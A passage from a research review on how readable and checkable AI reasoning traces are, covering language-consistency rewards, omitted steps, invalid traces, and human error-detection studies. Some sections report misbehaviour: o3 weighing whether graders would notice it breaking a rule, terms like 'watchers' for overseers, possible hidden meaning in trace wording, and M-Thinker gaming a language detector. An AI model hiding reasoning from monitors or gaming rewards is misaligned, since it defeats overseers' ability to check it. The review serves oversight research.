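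Language consistency gradually fell during training without the reward but held steady with it. With the reward, mathematics scores (AIME) were comparable and coding scores (LiveCodeBench) dropped slightly, though DeepSeek gives no figure for the drop. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer the more readable traces.

This result is the basis for the common claim that the reward barely reduces performance, but it covers a fairly mild case. DeepSeek's graph of consistency runs from 0.86 to 1.00, so even without the reward the model apparently wrote at least 86% of its words in the target language. Both benchmarks are also in English, one of the languages in which such models reason best. The test is therefore little evidence of how much performance would drop if a model had to reason in Thai or Ukrainian when it would otherwise use English.

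### Forcing a language without retraining

Qi and colleagues studied that harder case by testing six open models on 370 questions in each of 11 languages. The questions came from AIME, GPQA (a graduate-level science test), and MGSM (a multilingual set of grade-school math problems). They first instructed each model to think in a particular language. Then they also started the trace with a sentence in that language, such as "By request, I will start thinking in French", and let the model continue.

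The table shows the averages over all 11 languages for the two largest models, with the instruction alone and then with the added sentence. Skywork-OR1 is another family of open reasoning models.

| Model and questions | Traces in the requested language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1 32B, AIME | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
| Distilled R1 32B, GPQA | 42.3% → 96.6% | 40.3% → 33.4% |
| Distilled R1 32B, MGSM | 94.0% → 98.8% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
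| Skywork-OR1 32B, AIME | 32.9% → 95.8% | 44.8% → 29.6% |

The added sentence lowered accuracy a lot on hard questions. On the easier MGSM problems, the distilled model already used the requested language most of the time, so there was little to change. Qi and colleagues conclude that the loss in accuracy shrinks as models get larger, but their results don't support this consistently. On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter Skywork model lost 15.2 points and the 7-billion-parameter one lost 14.0.

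The 7-billion-parameter distilled model was also fine-tuned on 100 or 250 examples of reasoning in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. Even 100 examples made it use the requested language more often, but its accuracy still fell.

In the research on 15 languages, by contrast, forcing models to write in Latin or Han script raised accuracy. The two results are compatible because the interventions push models in different directions. Latin script includes English, and Han script is used for Chinese, so the restriction steers a model towards its strongest languages, while the added sentence often steered it away from them. Forcing a script also leaves the choice of language open, so a model restricted to Latin script can still reason in English about a French question. Qi and colleagues themselves found that reasoning in English gave higher accuracy, even when the question was in another language. However,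 the gain in accuracy doesn't help a reader who knows only Thai to check the reasoning.

The effect on accuracy also depends on the model and the language. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of opening sentence with eight open models on multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, also in 15 languages. For a 70-billion-parameter distilled R1, this raised the share of sentences in Yoruba from 9% to 94%, and accuracy fell only from 40% to 36%. In Spanish, the same model's accuracy rose from 68% to 79%. But the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 fell from 21% to 4% in Swahili. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the small model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

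Some of the measured drop in performance may come from limits on length. The same content can take many more tokens in one language than in another, so under a fixed token limit, a model that reasons in Greek may run out of room before one that reasons in English. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which describes a reasoning model for Greek, argues that a word limit is fairer than a token limit.

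### What stronger rewards cost

A developer can also train a model to reason in the reader's language. How much performance the model loses then depends heavily on how much the reward favours that language. In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards on a 7-billion-parameter distilled R1. They trained it in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai, and tested it on MMATH, a set of 374 mathematics problems.

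One version rewarded only right answers. Another gave 0.9 for a right answer and a bonus of 0.1 for using the language of the question. The paper's own version, M-Thinker, gave −1 to any response that was not entirely in that language. It also gave right answers a bonus if the reasoning resembled the model's own English reasoning on the same problem. Another language model judged the resemblance. The table shows averages over the five training languages.

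| Version | Responses in the question's language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 14.1% | 54.9% |
| Answer reward only | 0.0% | 65.9% |
| Small language bonus | 76.0% | 56.6% |
| M-Thinker, one round | 99.2% | 57.2% |
| M-Thinker, two rounds | 98.3% | 63.7% |

After one round of training, M-Thinker was almost 9 points less accurate than the model trained on answers alone. A second round narrowed the gap to about 2 points. But the answer-only model didn't get a second round, which might have improved it too, so holding traces to one language probably lowers accuracy by more than 2 points.

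Arithmetic helps explain why the small bonus worked in some languages and not in others. A model that abandons the question's language loses 0.1 of reward, which it makes up if switching raises its chance of a right answer by more than 0.1/0.9, or about 11 percentage points. In Korean, the answer-only model was 12.9 points more accurate than M-Thinker after one round, and the model trained with the small bonus never stayed in Korean. In French, the gap was 5.2 points, and the model trained with the bonus used French 99.5% of the time. Japanese doesn't fit, because the gap was 12.2 points and the model still used Japanese in 91% of responses.

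By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek's reward penalizes a complete switch of language much more than a few foreign words, which barely lower it. A trace with no words in the target language loses a full point, as much as a right answer is worth, so no gain in accuracy could make up for it.

Other teams report that language rewards lower accuracy. Park and colleagues added DeepSeek's reward to their training and found that it largely preserved Ukrainian and Korean but reduced accuracy by almost 5 to 10 points. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) used a reward of 1 if the reasoning matched the language of the question and 0 if it didn't. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this improved consistency in most languages but lowered accuracy, especially in languages with little training data. Starting the trace in the question's language worked better. Consistency reached 100% in ten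 languages, and the model still did better than one trained with ordinary GRPO.

*LANG* (2026) reports that making Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct restate the question in the target language before reasoning raised its language consistency on MMATH from 23.3% to 85.1%, but lowered its accuracy by 11.3%. The paper's own method, also called LANG, instead gives the model hints in several languages during training and rewards consistency. Across four models, it raised the share of MMATH responses that were both correct and in the right language by 24.1% over a GRPO baseline designed for consistency. This doesn't show that the model reasons as accurately as one that can reason in any language.

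*ExpLang* (2026) found that letting a model choose its thinking language during training improved accuracy more than training it only in English. It also warns that comparisons can overstate how well a model reasons in a language, because a model that switches to English still gets credit for the right answer. Its stricter score counts these switches as errors.

### When a model passes the language test but stays hard to read

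High consistency scores can mislead, because many of these rewards depend on software that identifies a text's language, and a model can learn to satisfy the software with unreadable text. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that M-Thinker's training often produced poor reasoning that contained Chinese and English words. It attributes this to the model using its stronger languages to earn the bonus for resembling English reasoning, while including just enough of the target language to pass the test. One example combines scraps of Thai, Chinese characters and broken mathematical notation.

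Zhang and colleagues had people check M-Thinker's responses to 20 questions per language. These readers found mixing in 7% of responses from the 7-billion-parameter model and 29% from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's results are evidence against Zhang and colleagues' conclusion from this check that the software is generally reliable enough for training. In the five training languages, the software accepted 99.5% of that model's responses, but readers found mixing in 31% of those they checked. The larger model also mixed languages in a quarter of its Thai responses.

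*Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) instead bases the reward on how closely a trace's wording matches a reference solution in the right language. A trace with only a few Swahili words would then get little reward, but the developer needs reference solutions, and the reward may discourage valid reasoning that uses different words.

### What a reader of one language can check

Suppose the model had written line 5 of the minibus trace, the false count of the multiples of 15, in Chinese. A person who reads only English could confirm the subtraction in the next line, 53 − 7 = 46, but could not find out where the 7 came from. For this reader, line 5 might as well be missing. The reader might still guess that 7 is meant to be the number of multiples of 15, count them and find the mistake, because mathematical notation is largely the same in every language. A trace about a medical diagnosis would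 offer much less help.

The right language for a trace therefore depends on who checks it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* treats an English trace that Greek users can't read as a defect. A safety team that works in English would prefer English traces even for Greek questions, and the accuracy results suggest that using them would usually reduce accuracy only a little and might even improve it. Most language consistency rewards instead favor the language of the question, which suits the user but not necessarily the safety team.

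Translation could let the model reason in its best language while each reader uses their own. Zhang and colleagues describe translating and summarising English answers as standard practice in industry, although it requires extra models and computing power. But a translation, like a summary, can hide or add mistakes, and a reader who doesn't know the original language can't tell when it has. If a trace has broken down into fragments of several languages, a fluent translation would have to invent some of the meaning.

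None of these studies tested whether people find as many errors in translated traces as in the originals. The closest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who swapped traces between languages and measured how this affected the model's answers. Even with identical traces, accuracy changed with the language of the question. They also cut traces short or inserted errors into them, and found that models relied on their traces more in languages other than English, though less so as the models got larger.

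A translated trace is weak evidence about what determined the model's answer, because the model might have responded differently to the translated words. Translation interferes less with checking whether the argument holds, since a sound proof remains sound when translated accurately. The original should stay beside the translation so that someone who reads both languages can check any doubtful step.

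## Do traces leave out steps that a checker needs?

A trace can be in the reader's language, short and orderly, and still leave out the step that most needs checking. Suppose a model solves the minibus problem by writing, "47 pupils qualify. 47 ÷ 12 is about 3.9, so the school needs 4 minibuses." Both sentences are clear and correct, but neither shows how the model got 47, so a reader who wants to check that number has to redo most of the problem.

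An outcome reward doesn't discourage a model from leaving out steps that a checker needs. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, using a stack of layers. If a calculation fits within those layers, the model can use the result without writing out the working. If a chain of calculations, each depending on the last, is too long to fit, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A trace therefore only needs to contain what the model can't work out internally. Roytburg and colleagues warn that a trace compressed to that minimum would lack steps that a weaker reader needs.

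To measure this limit, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained a very small model, with 124 million parameters, to answer synthetic school mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. It solved every problem with up to four arithmetic operations, 94% of those with seven, 58% of those with ten, and 25% of those with fifteen. Always answering zero would have solved about 15% of the fifteen-operation problems, not far below the model's score. The same kind of model, trained to write out its steps, solved 99% of them.

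Larger models can probably leave more steps out of the trace. They do more computation per token, which gives them more opportunity to reason in activations instead, as OpenAI argued in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). Models are more likely to write out hard steps than easy ones. METR, which evaluates AI models, looked at cases where a model could use a clue only by reasoning in writing. In almost all of them, the trace contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that the model was using the clue (*June August 2025 progress report*, 2025). But a strong model may leave out a step that is easy for it and hard for the person or weaker model checking the trace.

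### How complete a trace looks depends on the reader

Emmons and colleagues use a coverage score meant to detect missing steps. One of their examples asks for the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. The trace "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets full marks for legibility but only 2 out of 4 for coverage, because it doesn't explain the 25. A trace that shows all the arithmetic but doesn't mention the Pythagorean theorem gets 3 for coverage.

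On hard problems that the models had solved, coverage averaged 98.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and 96.7% for gpt-oss-120B. But the grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found that some of R1's traces lacked most of the required calculations, and that Qwen3-235B sometimes claimed to recall an intermediate result from a textbook without explaining it.

These high scores don't show that a weaker reader could follow the traces. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the grader's ability implicitly determines which steps a trace may skip. A strong grader may fill in a missing step so easily that it doesn't count the step as missing.

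### Measuring how much a trace helps a weaker model

Roytburg and colleagues tested traces on weaker readers. They gave twelve open reasoning models the same 7,033 questions and collected 84,396 traces. The questions included 5,000 from MATH, 448 from GPQA and 1,585 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

They then took traces that had reached the right answer and cut each one off at many points, three sentences apart. They gave a weak model the part before the cut and let it generate up to 1,024 more tokens to finish the problem. The main weak models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B, with about one billion.

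If a trace's early steps are useful, the weak model should start getting the answer right well before the end. Roytburg and colleagues call this transfer utility. First-order transfer utility (FOTU) is the weak models' average accuracy over all the cut-off points:

$$\text{FOTU}(T) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mu_T(x)$$

Here T is the reasoning model that wrote the traces, and X is the set of cut-off points, from 2% to 100% of the trace in steps of 2%. The term μ_T(x) is the weak models' accuracy after reading the first x% of T's traces.

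Suppose two reasoning models solve the minibus problem. The first shows its working throughout. The second spends most of its trace restating the question, then gives 47 without explanation. Two weak models try to answer the problem after reading each trace up to each of five cut-off points. The table shows how many of them answer correctly at each point.

| Trace | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | FOTU |
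|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full working | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 70% |
| Count given without working | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 30% |

For the first trace, the average is (0 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.7.

A trace that announced the answer in its first line would also get a high FOTU, so Roytburg and colleagues added a second measure. Second-order transfer utility (SOTU) is higher when the useful information is spread evenly through a model's traces. It uses the point at which a weak model first answers each problem correctly:

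$$\text{SOTU}(T) = \frac{-\sum_{x \in X} h(x) \log h(x)}{\log |X|}$$

Here h(x) is the share of traces for which the first right answer comes at cut-off x, and the final score is the average over the weak models. With five cut-off points and four traces, first right answers at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% give a score of log 4 / log 5, or 86%. If all four come at the same point, the score is 0.

### The most accurate model ranked second to last

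The table shows half of the twelve models. Rank 1 means the shortest or least repetitive traces, or the highest transfer utility.

| Model | Accuracy | Shortest | Least repetitive | FOTU | SOTU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 81% | 4 | 1 | 11 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
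| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2 |

The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120B, also repeated itself least, yet its traces ranked 11th of 12 for FOTU. The three models whose traces helped most wrote the longest ones. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 tokens per trace, compared with 686 for Gemma-3-12B. Text that a strong reader finds redundant may restate a premise that a small model would otherwise miss.

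Roytburg and colleagues overstate their finding when they conclude that the highest-performing models rank lowest for transfer utility. Only the two gpt-oss models were more accurate than Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1, which ranked first and third for transfer utility. The correlation between accuracy and FOTU was a modest −0.39, based on only twelve models.

Long traces could also have an unfair advantage. A weak model that sees 60% of a trace might copy an answer already stated there. Roytburg and colleagues therefore recalculated the rankings using only the text before the right answer first appeared. The new rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the originals. Adjusting for length gave a correlation of 0.73. Copying and length may therefore explain part of the ranking, but much of the ranking remains after these adjustments.

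Finishing a trace is a different task from checking one, so Roytburg and colleagues also had weak models judge whether complete traces were correct. To make wrong traces of comparable difficulty, a larger model inserted a wrong answer partway through a trace and edited the rest to match. The results depended on the subject:

- On MATH, Phi-3-Mini raised fewer false alarms about traces from models with high FOTU. The correlation between FOTU and precision, the share of flagged traces that really were wrong, was 0.90, or 0.84 after adjusting for length.
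- On the LSAT questions, precision again rose with FOTU, but Phi-3-Mini did not catch more of the errors.
- On GPQA, the relationship disappeared after adjusting for length. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the small models lacked the scientific knowledge to check these traces, however fully the steps were written out.

They also tested mathematics traces with naturally occurring errors. The weak models' F1 score, which combines precision with the share of errors caught, was 0.85 on R1's traces but 0.47 on gpt-oss-120B's. This comparison is less reliable because they used problems that most of the models had failed and did not match the traces for difficulty. OpenAI likewise found that longer traces tend to be easier to monitor automatically.

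The main limit of this work is that the readers were small models, not people. A person can fill in a missing line of algebra that a one-billion-parameter model can't, but may lose track of the argument in 5,000 tokens of repetition. Roytburg and colleagues say that readability could differ for people and leave testing this to future work. Their results are good evidence that tidy traces can omit steps a weak model needs, but they don't show that people would check the longer traces more accurately.

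Training on existing reward models would probably not fix the omissions. These models learn to score responses, often from data on which responses people prefer. On problems that all twelve reasoning models had solved, scores from two reward models had almost no correlation with FOTU.

### Right answers with invalid traces

A weak model's success doesn't show that the trace it read was sound. Soundness is hard to check directly in ordinary language, so Puduppully and colleagues used iGSM, a set of synthetic school mathematics problems. Each problem describes quantities, such as the number of owls in an ocean or organs in each owl, and gives rules for calculating some from others. The software that generates a problem records these dependencies, so a program can check every step of a trace. It checks that each name is defined, each step uses the right quantities, the arithmetic is correct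 and the trace ends with the quantity in the question.

Puduppully and colleagues trained small models from scratch on these problems, using only valid traces with no unnecessary steps. The training problems had up to 15 operations, and the hardest test problems had 23. The table shows how one model did on 4,096 problems at each of three levels.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
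|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Right answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| Invalid traces among these that failed only on dependencies | 95.0% | 78.1% | 51.2% |

On the hardest problems, 750 of 2,376 right answers had invalid traces. Of these, 384 passed every check of syntax and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities or, in a few cases, a quantity that wasn't in the problem. Most of the others contained text that the program could not parse.

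One question gave the number of thalami in each stork as 7 more than the number of organs in each owl. In its trace, the model instead added 7 to the number of cells in each owl. Both numbers were 0, so the sum was correct and the rest of the trace was unaffected. Someone who checked only the arithmetic would miss the error. To find it, they would have to go back to the question and see which quantity the step should have used.

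In another trace, the model needed the number of organs in each woodpecker but had never written out the calculation. It wrote the symbol for a different quantity, whose value was 13, but used 0, the correct number of organs. It may have worked out this number internally, or it may have guessed, since zeros are common in these problems.

The artificial arithmetic probably makes lucky right answers more common than they would be in ordinary arithmetic. All calculations are modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. Two quantities are therefore fairly likely to have the same value, and multiplying by zero erases earlier mistakes. Of the 377 traces on the hardest problems that had a wrong input but otherwise passed, 234 reached the right answer because the wrong quantity or result happened to have the right value, and 119 because a later step multiplied the mistake by zero.

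These were also tiny models trained to imitate traces for one task, without reinforcement learning, so 31.6% is not an estimate for DeepSeek-R1 or any commercial model. Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating to frontier systems. The result is still worrying because the model's traces became less reliable as the problems grew harder than those in training, even though the training traces were all valid and training did not reward the model for hiding anything.

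Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. One was trained on traces from other problems. It correctly answered 82% of problems in the training range, mostly short ones, but none of its traces were about the problem it was answering. Another was trained on traces in which the first 10% of sentences were scrambled into a single block. It was about as accurate as the model trained on intact traces, even on harder problems, but none of its traces passed the checks.

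With 30% of the sentences in its trace scrambled, a model still solved 75% of the fifteen-operation problems, three times as many as the model that wrote no trace. A partly unreadable trace can therefore help a model. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the scrambled block from that of the intact sentences after it. The model may also have worked out the early steps internally.

### Noise or private meaning?

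Some of OpenAI's traces are grammatical in places but contain words that make no obvious sense. OpenAI published examples in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a study of its o3 model during reinforcement learning and before safety training. In a test that forbade using code for calculations, the model considered whether anyone would notice and wrote, "They can inspect vantage of conversation". In another test it wrote, "The final reward of this conversation (makes illusions) may test". A reader can tell that the model expects someone to watch or grade it, but not what "vantage" and "illusions" mean here.

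Researchers disagree about whether such words are noise or carry a meaning that outsiders can't read. The best evidence that they carry meaning comes from more ordinary words. OpenAI tracked "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" through o3's training. The model rarely used them early on, but later used them more, and increasingly to refer to whatever was overseeing or grading it from outside the scenario. OpenAI's researchers noticed this only after extensive manual review. They contrast these terms with "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows", which they associate with degenerate reasoning.

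"Redwood" is a similar case. METR reported that GPT-5 sometimes realised it was being tested but wrongly attributed the test to organisations such as Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI suggests that this may not have been a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything related to AI safety or evaluation. If so, a reader who takes the word to mean the organisation would misunderstand the trace. A readability score would probably not detect this, because each word looks normal.

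*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes six possible causes of strange wording. Several could operate together, and each leads to different predictions.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model has developed a more efficient language | Removing the odd words hurts performance a great deal |
| The words are by-products that training reinforced by accident | Removing them hurts little or not at all |
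| Filler helps the model break out of a repetitive line of thought | The words come in large blocks, and removing them hurts somewhat |
| The model is hiding its reasoning | The words are more common when people are likely to read the trace |
| The wording drifts at random | Penalising it costs no accuracy |
| Two learned habits conflict | The words appear mainly on unusual questions |

1a3orn finds it hard to believe that models deliberately hide their reasoning unless the developer trains them based on what their traces contain. 1a3orn also argues that random drift is probably not the whole explanation, because penalising non-human language seems to hurt performance somewhat. The language consistency rewards described earlier often reduced accuracy, but they penalised switching between human languages, which may have little to do with strange English.

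The by-product explanation fits how outcome rewards work, since training reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including words that didn't help it succeed. Bronson Schoen, who co-wrote OpenAI's study, replied to the essay by quoting Meta's report on its coding model CWM. Meta found that gibberish usually lowers reward and becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning, but can increase later when some attempts containing gibberish succeed and training reinforces them. This shows that training can spread gibberish, but not whether the gibberish helped.

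Deleting the odd words and measuring how much performance falls may not show whether the words mean anything. According to another reply to the essay, the model then has to continue from text unlike what it normally writes, and its performance might fall for that reason alone, even if the words meant nothing.

Another reply suggests that information could hide in normal-looking word choices, such as whether a model writes "firm plan" or "robust plan". 1a3orn answers that such words already differ in meaning, so a model has little reason to invent a second code. This is a reasonable argument against an elaborate secret language, but it doesn't rule out the gradual change that OpenAI observed in "watchers". Other replies argue, though, that "watchers" is a natural word for people who might read one's thoughts.

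The two sides may be right about different words. OpenAI's comparison across training is fairly good evidence that "watchers" and "scoreboard" had a consistent use, but nobody has shown what "illusions" contributes. Both kinds of word can appear in the same trace, so a checker risks missing a reference to a grader by skipping every strange word, or finding meaning in noise by interpreting them all. OpenAI could compare many traces from successive stages of training to see how a word's use changed, which an outsider with a single trace can't do.

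## How well do people find errors in a reasoning trace?

Most people can find a planted mistake in a tidy explanation of a few steps, but between one in eight and one in three fail to name the right step when they read it as plain text. The evidence is less direct for raw traces, which can have hundreds of steps. Much of it comes from readers' own accounts and from researchers who hired experts to mark errors.

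### One planted error in four steps

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested whether the format of an explanation affects how well people check it. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, logic and factual question-answering problems in six formats. These included writing plain step-by-step text, writing a plan before carrying it out, splitting the problem into subquestions, and filling in a general template. They kept only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 solved correctly in every format. The explanations averaged 3.8 steps.

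For nine of these problems, Lim and colleagues planted a single error in some of the explanations, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Each of 50 participants, recruited from university classes, saw one problem in all six formats, with an error in some of them. For each version, they picked the step they thought was wrong or chose "no error" or "I cannot determine".

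| Format | Reported a problem in a faulty explanation | Named the right step | False alarms on sound explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 2 of 26 |
| Subquestions | 24 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 5 of 24 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 5 of 26 |
| General template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 27 | 4 of 23 |

Lim and colleagues report a 95.5% success rate for locating errors in plain text, but this covers only the 22 people who named a step, 21 of whom named the right one. Two others missed the error altogether, so the rate among everyone who saw a faulty explanation was 87.5%. The false-alarm rate was 7.7% (two of 26 responses), and Lim and colleagues counted "I cannot determine" as a false alarm.

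Nearly everyone noticed that something was wrong, whatever the format, but the formats differed in how well people could locate the error. Only 12 of 24 readers of the plan-first format named the right step, compared with 21 of 24 for another format. That difference is probably not due to chance. Perhaps the plan-first format is harder to check because the plan and the solution cover the same ground, so it is hard to decide where the mistake began. False alarms differed by only three responses between the two formats, which could well be due to chance.

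Participants were poor judges of which formats helped them. Thirteen of the 50 chose the plan-first format as the most helpful overall, and 11 chose plain text. When asked which format made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, 13 chose subquestions and 10 chose plain text, although readers of subquestions were worse at locating errors and raised more false alarms than readers of plain text. *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch between preference and performance in a study of trust with 204 people.

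The task was easier than real checking because each participant saw the same problem six times, so anyone who had already read a sound version could compare its numbers with those in a faulty one. Even so, of the 21 people who located the error in plain text, only 10 correctly identified the kind of mistake from a short list of descriptions.

### Interactive explanations

Displaying the same reasoning differently can help people find errors in it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues gave each of 125 undergraduates ten explanations of grade-school mathematics problems. Each explanation had four to seven steps, and nine of the ten contained a different kind of error, such as a missing step, a wrong unit conversion or a number miscopied from the question.

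Each student used one of four versions of the explanation. The first was plain text. The second showed the text one step at a time, the third turned it into lines of simplified computer code, and the fourth drew it as a graph with arrows between quantities. The last three were interactive. They kept the question and a summary of its numbers beside the explanation, and gave each quantity its own colour.

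| Version | Judged correctly whether the explanation was sound | Named the faulty step | Average time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

A student who called every explanation faulty would have scored 90% in the first column, higher than any of the four groups. Naming the faulty step is a fairer test, because a random choice among four to seven steps would be right only about a fifth of the time. On that test, students using the interactive versions scored 13 to 19 percentage points higher than those reading plain text, and the differences were statistically significant.

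The evidence for faster checking is weak. The groups' average times differed by less than seven seconds, while individual times within each group typically varied by about 40 seconds, and no interactive version was significantly faster than plain text. Zhou and colleagues report the same test statistic, 13.12, for overall accuracy, naming the faulty step, and time. At least two of those three figures are probably copying mistakes, so the comparisons between pairs of versions are safer to rely on.

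The study doesn't show which feature helped. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three interactive versions, which suggests that their shared features, such as the question beside the explanation, mattered more than the graph or the code. A display like this makes it easy to notice that a step uses the wrong number from the question. It would help less with line 5 of the minibus trace, where the reader has to recount the multiples of 15.

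Readers of plain text did much better in the experiment by Lim and colleagues (87.5%) than in the one by Zhou and colleagues (66.1%). Zhou and colleagues used slightly longer explanations with a wider range of errors, and their students had no second version of the problem for comparison. Any of these differences could explain the gap. Success rates evidently vary a good deal even among short explanations, so neither figure is a safe estimate of how well people check reasoning in general.

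Neither experiment provides much evidence about false alarms. Lim and colleagues had only 26 responses to sound explanations in plain text, and each student in the other study saw only one sound explanation. Those students could also have worked out after a few items that most explanations were faulty and searched with that in mind, whereas an engineer checking a single trace doesn't know whether it contains an error.

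### What readers say about long traces

*When the Chain Breaks* began with an online survey of nine experienced users of reasoning models. The users read a trace containing errors, tried to understand it, looked for the wrong steps and tried to explain what caused them.

Several participants complained that the trace was too long and repetitive and had no summary. Four said they could not connect conclusions to their premises, which the researchers attribute to the model correcting itself and changing direction. One said the trace jumped abruptly to steps that had little to do with the previous ones. To find errors, one participant first checked whether the model's plan was reasonable, another looked at the key assumptions and results, and another searched the repetitive passages.

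These difficulties match the traces described earlier, in which a step may depend on premises that are pages back and that the model may have since withdrawn. But nine people's descriptions of what they found hard don't measure how many errors they missed.

*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people understand real traces from DeepSeek-R1. Eighteen participants each read three traces, one as raw text, one as nested blocks with summaries, and one as a timeline. The questions R1 had answered were easy. In one, it had to work out how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. R1 still checked itself at length. In the trace for a reading-comprehension question, 88.3% of the steps were verification and refinement.

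When participants read the raw text, they misjudged the share of R1's trace that was verification by a median of 14.6 percentage points. The median error was 0.3 points with the two visual versions, as expected, because both displayed the share on screen. Summarising the model's strategy was a better test. Two researchers scored the summaries from 0 to 2 without knowing which version the participant had used, and the median score was 1.0 for the raw text and 1.5 for each visual version.

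The visual versions did not help with everything. Eleven of the 18 could identify the point at which R1 became confident of its answer when they used the raw text, compared with 13 when they used the blocks and eight when they used the timeline. People found the visual versions easier to use (one compared the raw trace to "a book without chapters") but were not significantly faster with them.

Felder and colleagues did not ask anyone to find a faulty step. A clear overview might help a checker decide where to look, but it might also lead the checker to trust another language model's summary of a passage that contains the mistake.

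### Experts who mark errors for a living

Testing automatic checkers requires traces in which somebody has already marked the errors, and the effort this takes is some of the best evidence of how hard errors are to find. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, assembled 1,236 traces, averaging 4,418 tokens, from three reasoning models, including R1. People with master's degrees and doctorates marked the errors.

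He and colleagues had annotators check traces by section, because marking every step of a long trace would have been too difficult and many steps were too small to matter. GPT-4 grouped the steps into sections, each covering one subtask, with an average of 16 sections per trace. For each faulty section, the annotators recorded the first wrong step, explained the error and corrected it. Software had already picked out traces likely to contain errors, so the annotators didn't have to search through sound ones. The annotators judged 27% of the reasoning redundant and about two-thirds of the model's reflections useless.

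Grouping made the work manageable, but *When the Chain Breaks* reports that the section labels omitted errors that the model had later corrected. Ten annotators, nine of them doctoral students or graduates, then marked 13 of the traces sentence by sentence. These traces had 2,030 sentences, of which 1,171 contained a checkable claim, an average of about 156 sentences and 90 checkable claims per trace.

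Checking harder mathematics takes even longer. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), experts marked each step in models' solutions to difficult open-ended problems. Most of them had advanced graduate-level education in mathematics, and they had official solutions to compare against. Each solution then went through three more rounds of human review. The whole process took more than 500 hours. An ordinary reader doesn't have an official solution or reviewers to catch mistakes.

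### How often experts agree

Even trained annotators often disagree about which steps are wrong, and the usual way of reporting agreement can hide this. For *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people reviewed saved records of AI agents working on reasoning problems and decided whether each record contained each of 17 kinds of error. They agreed on 86.8% of these decisions. But most kinds of error are absent from most records, so two people who seldom report errors will agree most of the time by chance.

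Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The two annotators had a kappa of 0.47, which implies a chance agreement of about 75%, since (0.868 − 0.75) / 0.25 is 0.47. Their agreement was therefore a little less than halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

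The three evaluators for *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) seemed to do better. They marked errors in the steps of puzzle solutions, and each pair agreed 89% to 93% of the time. But these percentages aren't corrected for chance, so some of that agreement may also be luck.

People disagreed about reasoning steps even before traces became long. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, published before the current kind of reasoning model appeared, five people judged each step of a model's answer. Their agreement on whether a step followed logically was 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that allows for chance. In 18% of the answers, at least one step had no majority verdict.

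One reason for this is that annotators disagree about exploratory reasoning, meaning approaches that a model tries and then drops. It was the largest source of disagreement in the trial by Yeadon and colleagues, where pairs of annotators agreed on the exact faulty step only 43% of the time. The solutions in that trial had a dozen or so numbered steps, but in a raw trace from R1, exploration can take up most of the text.

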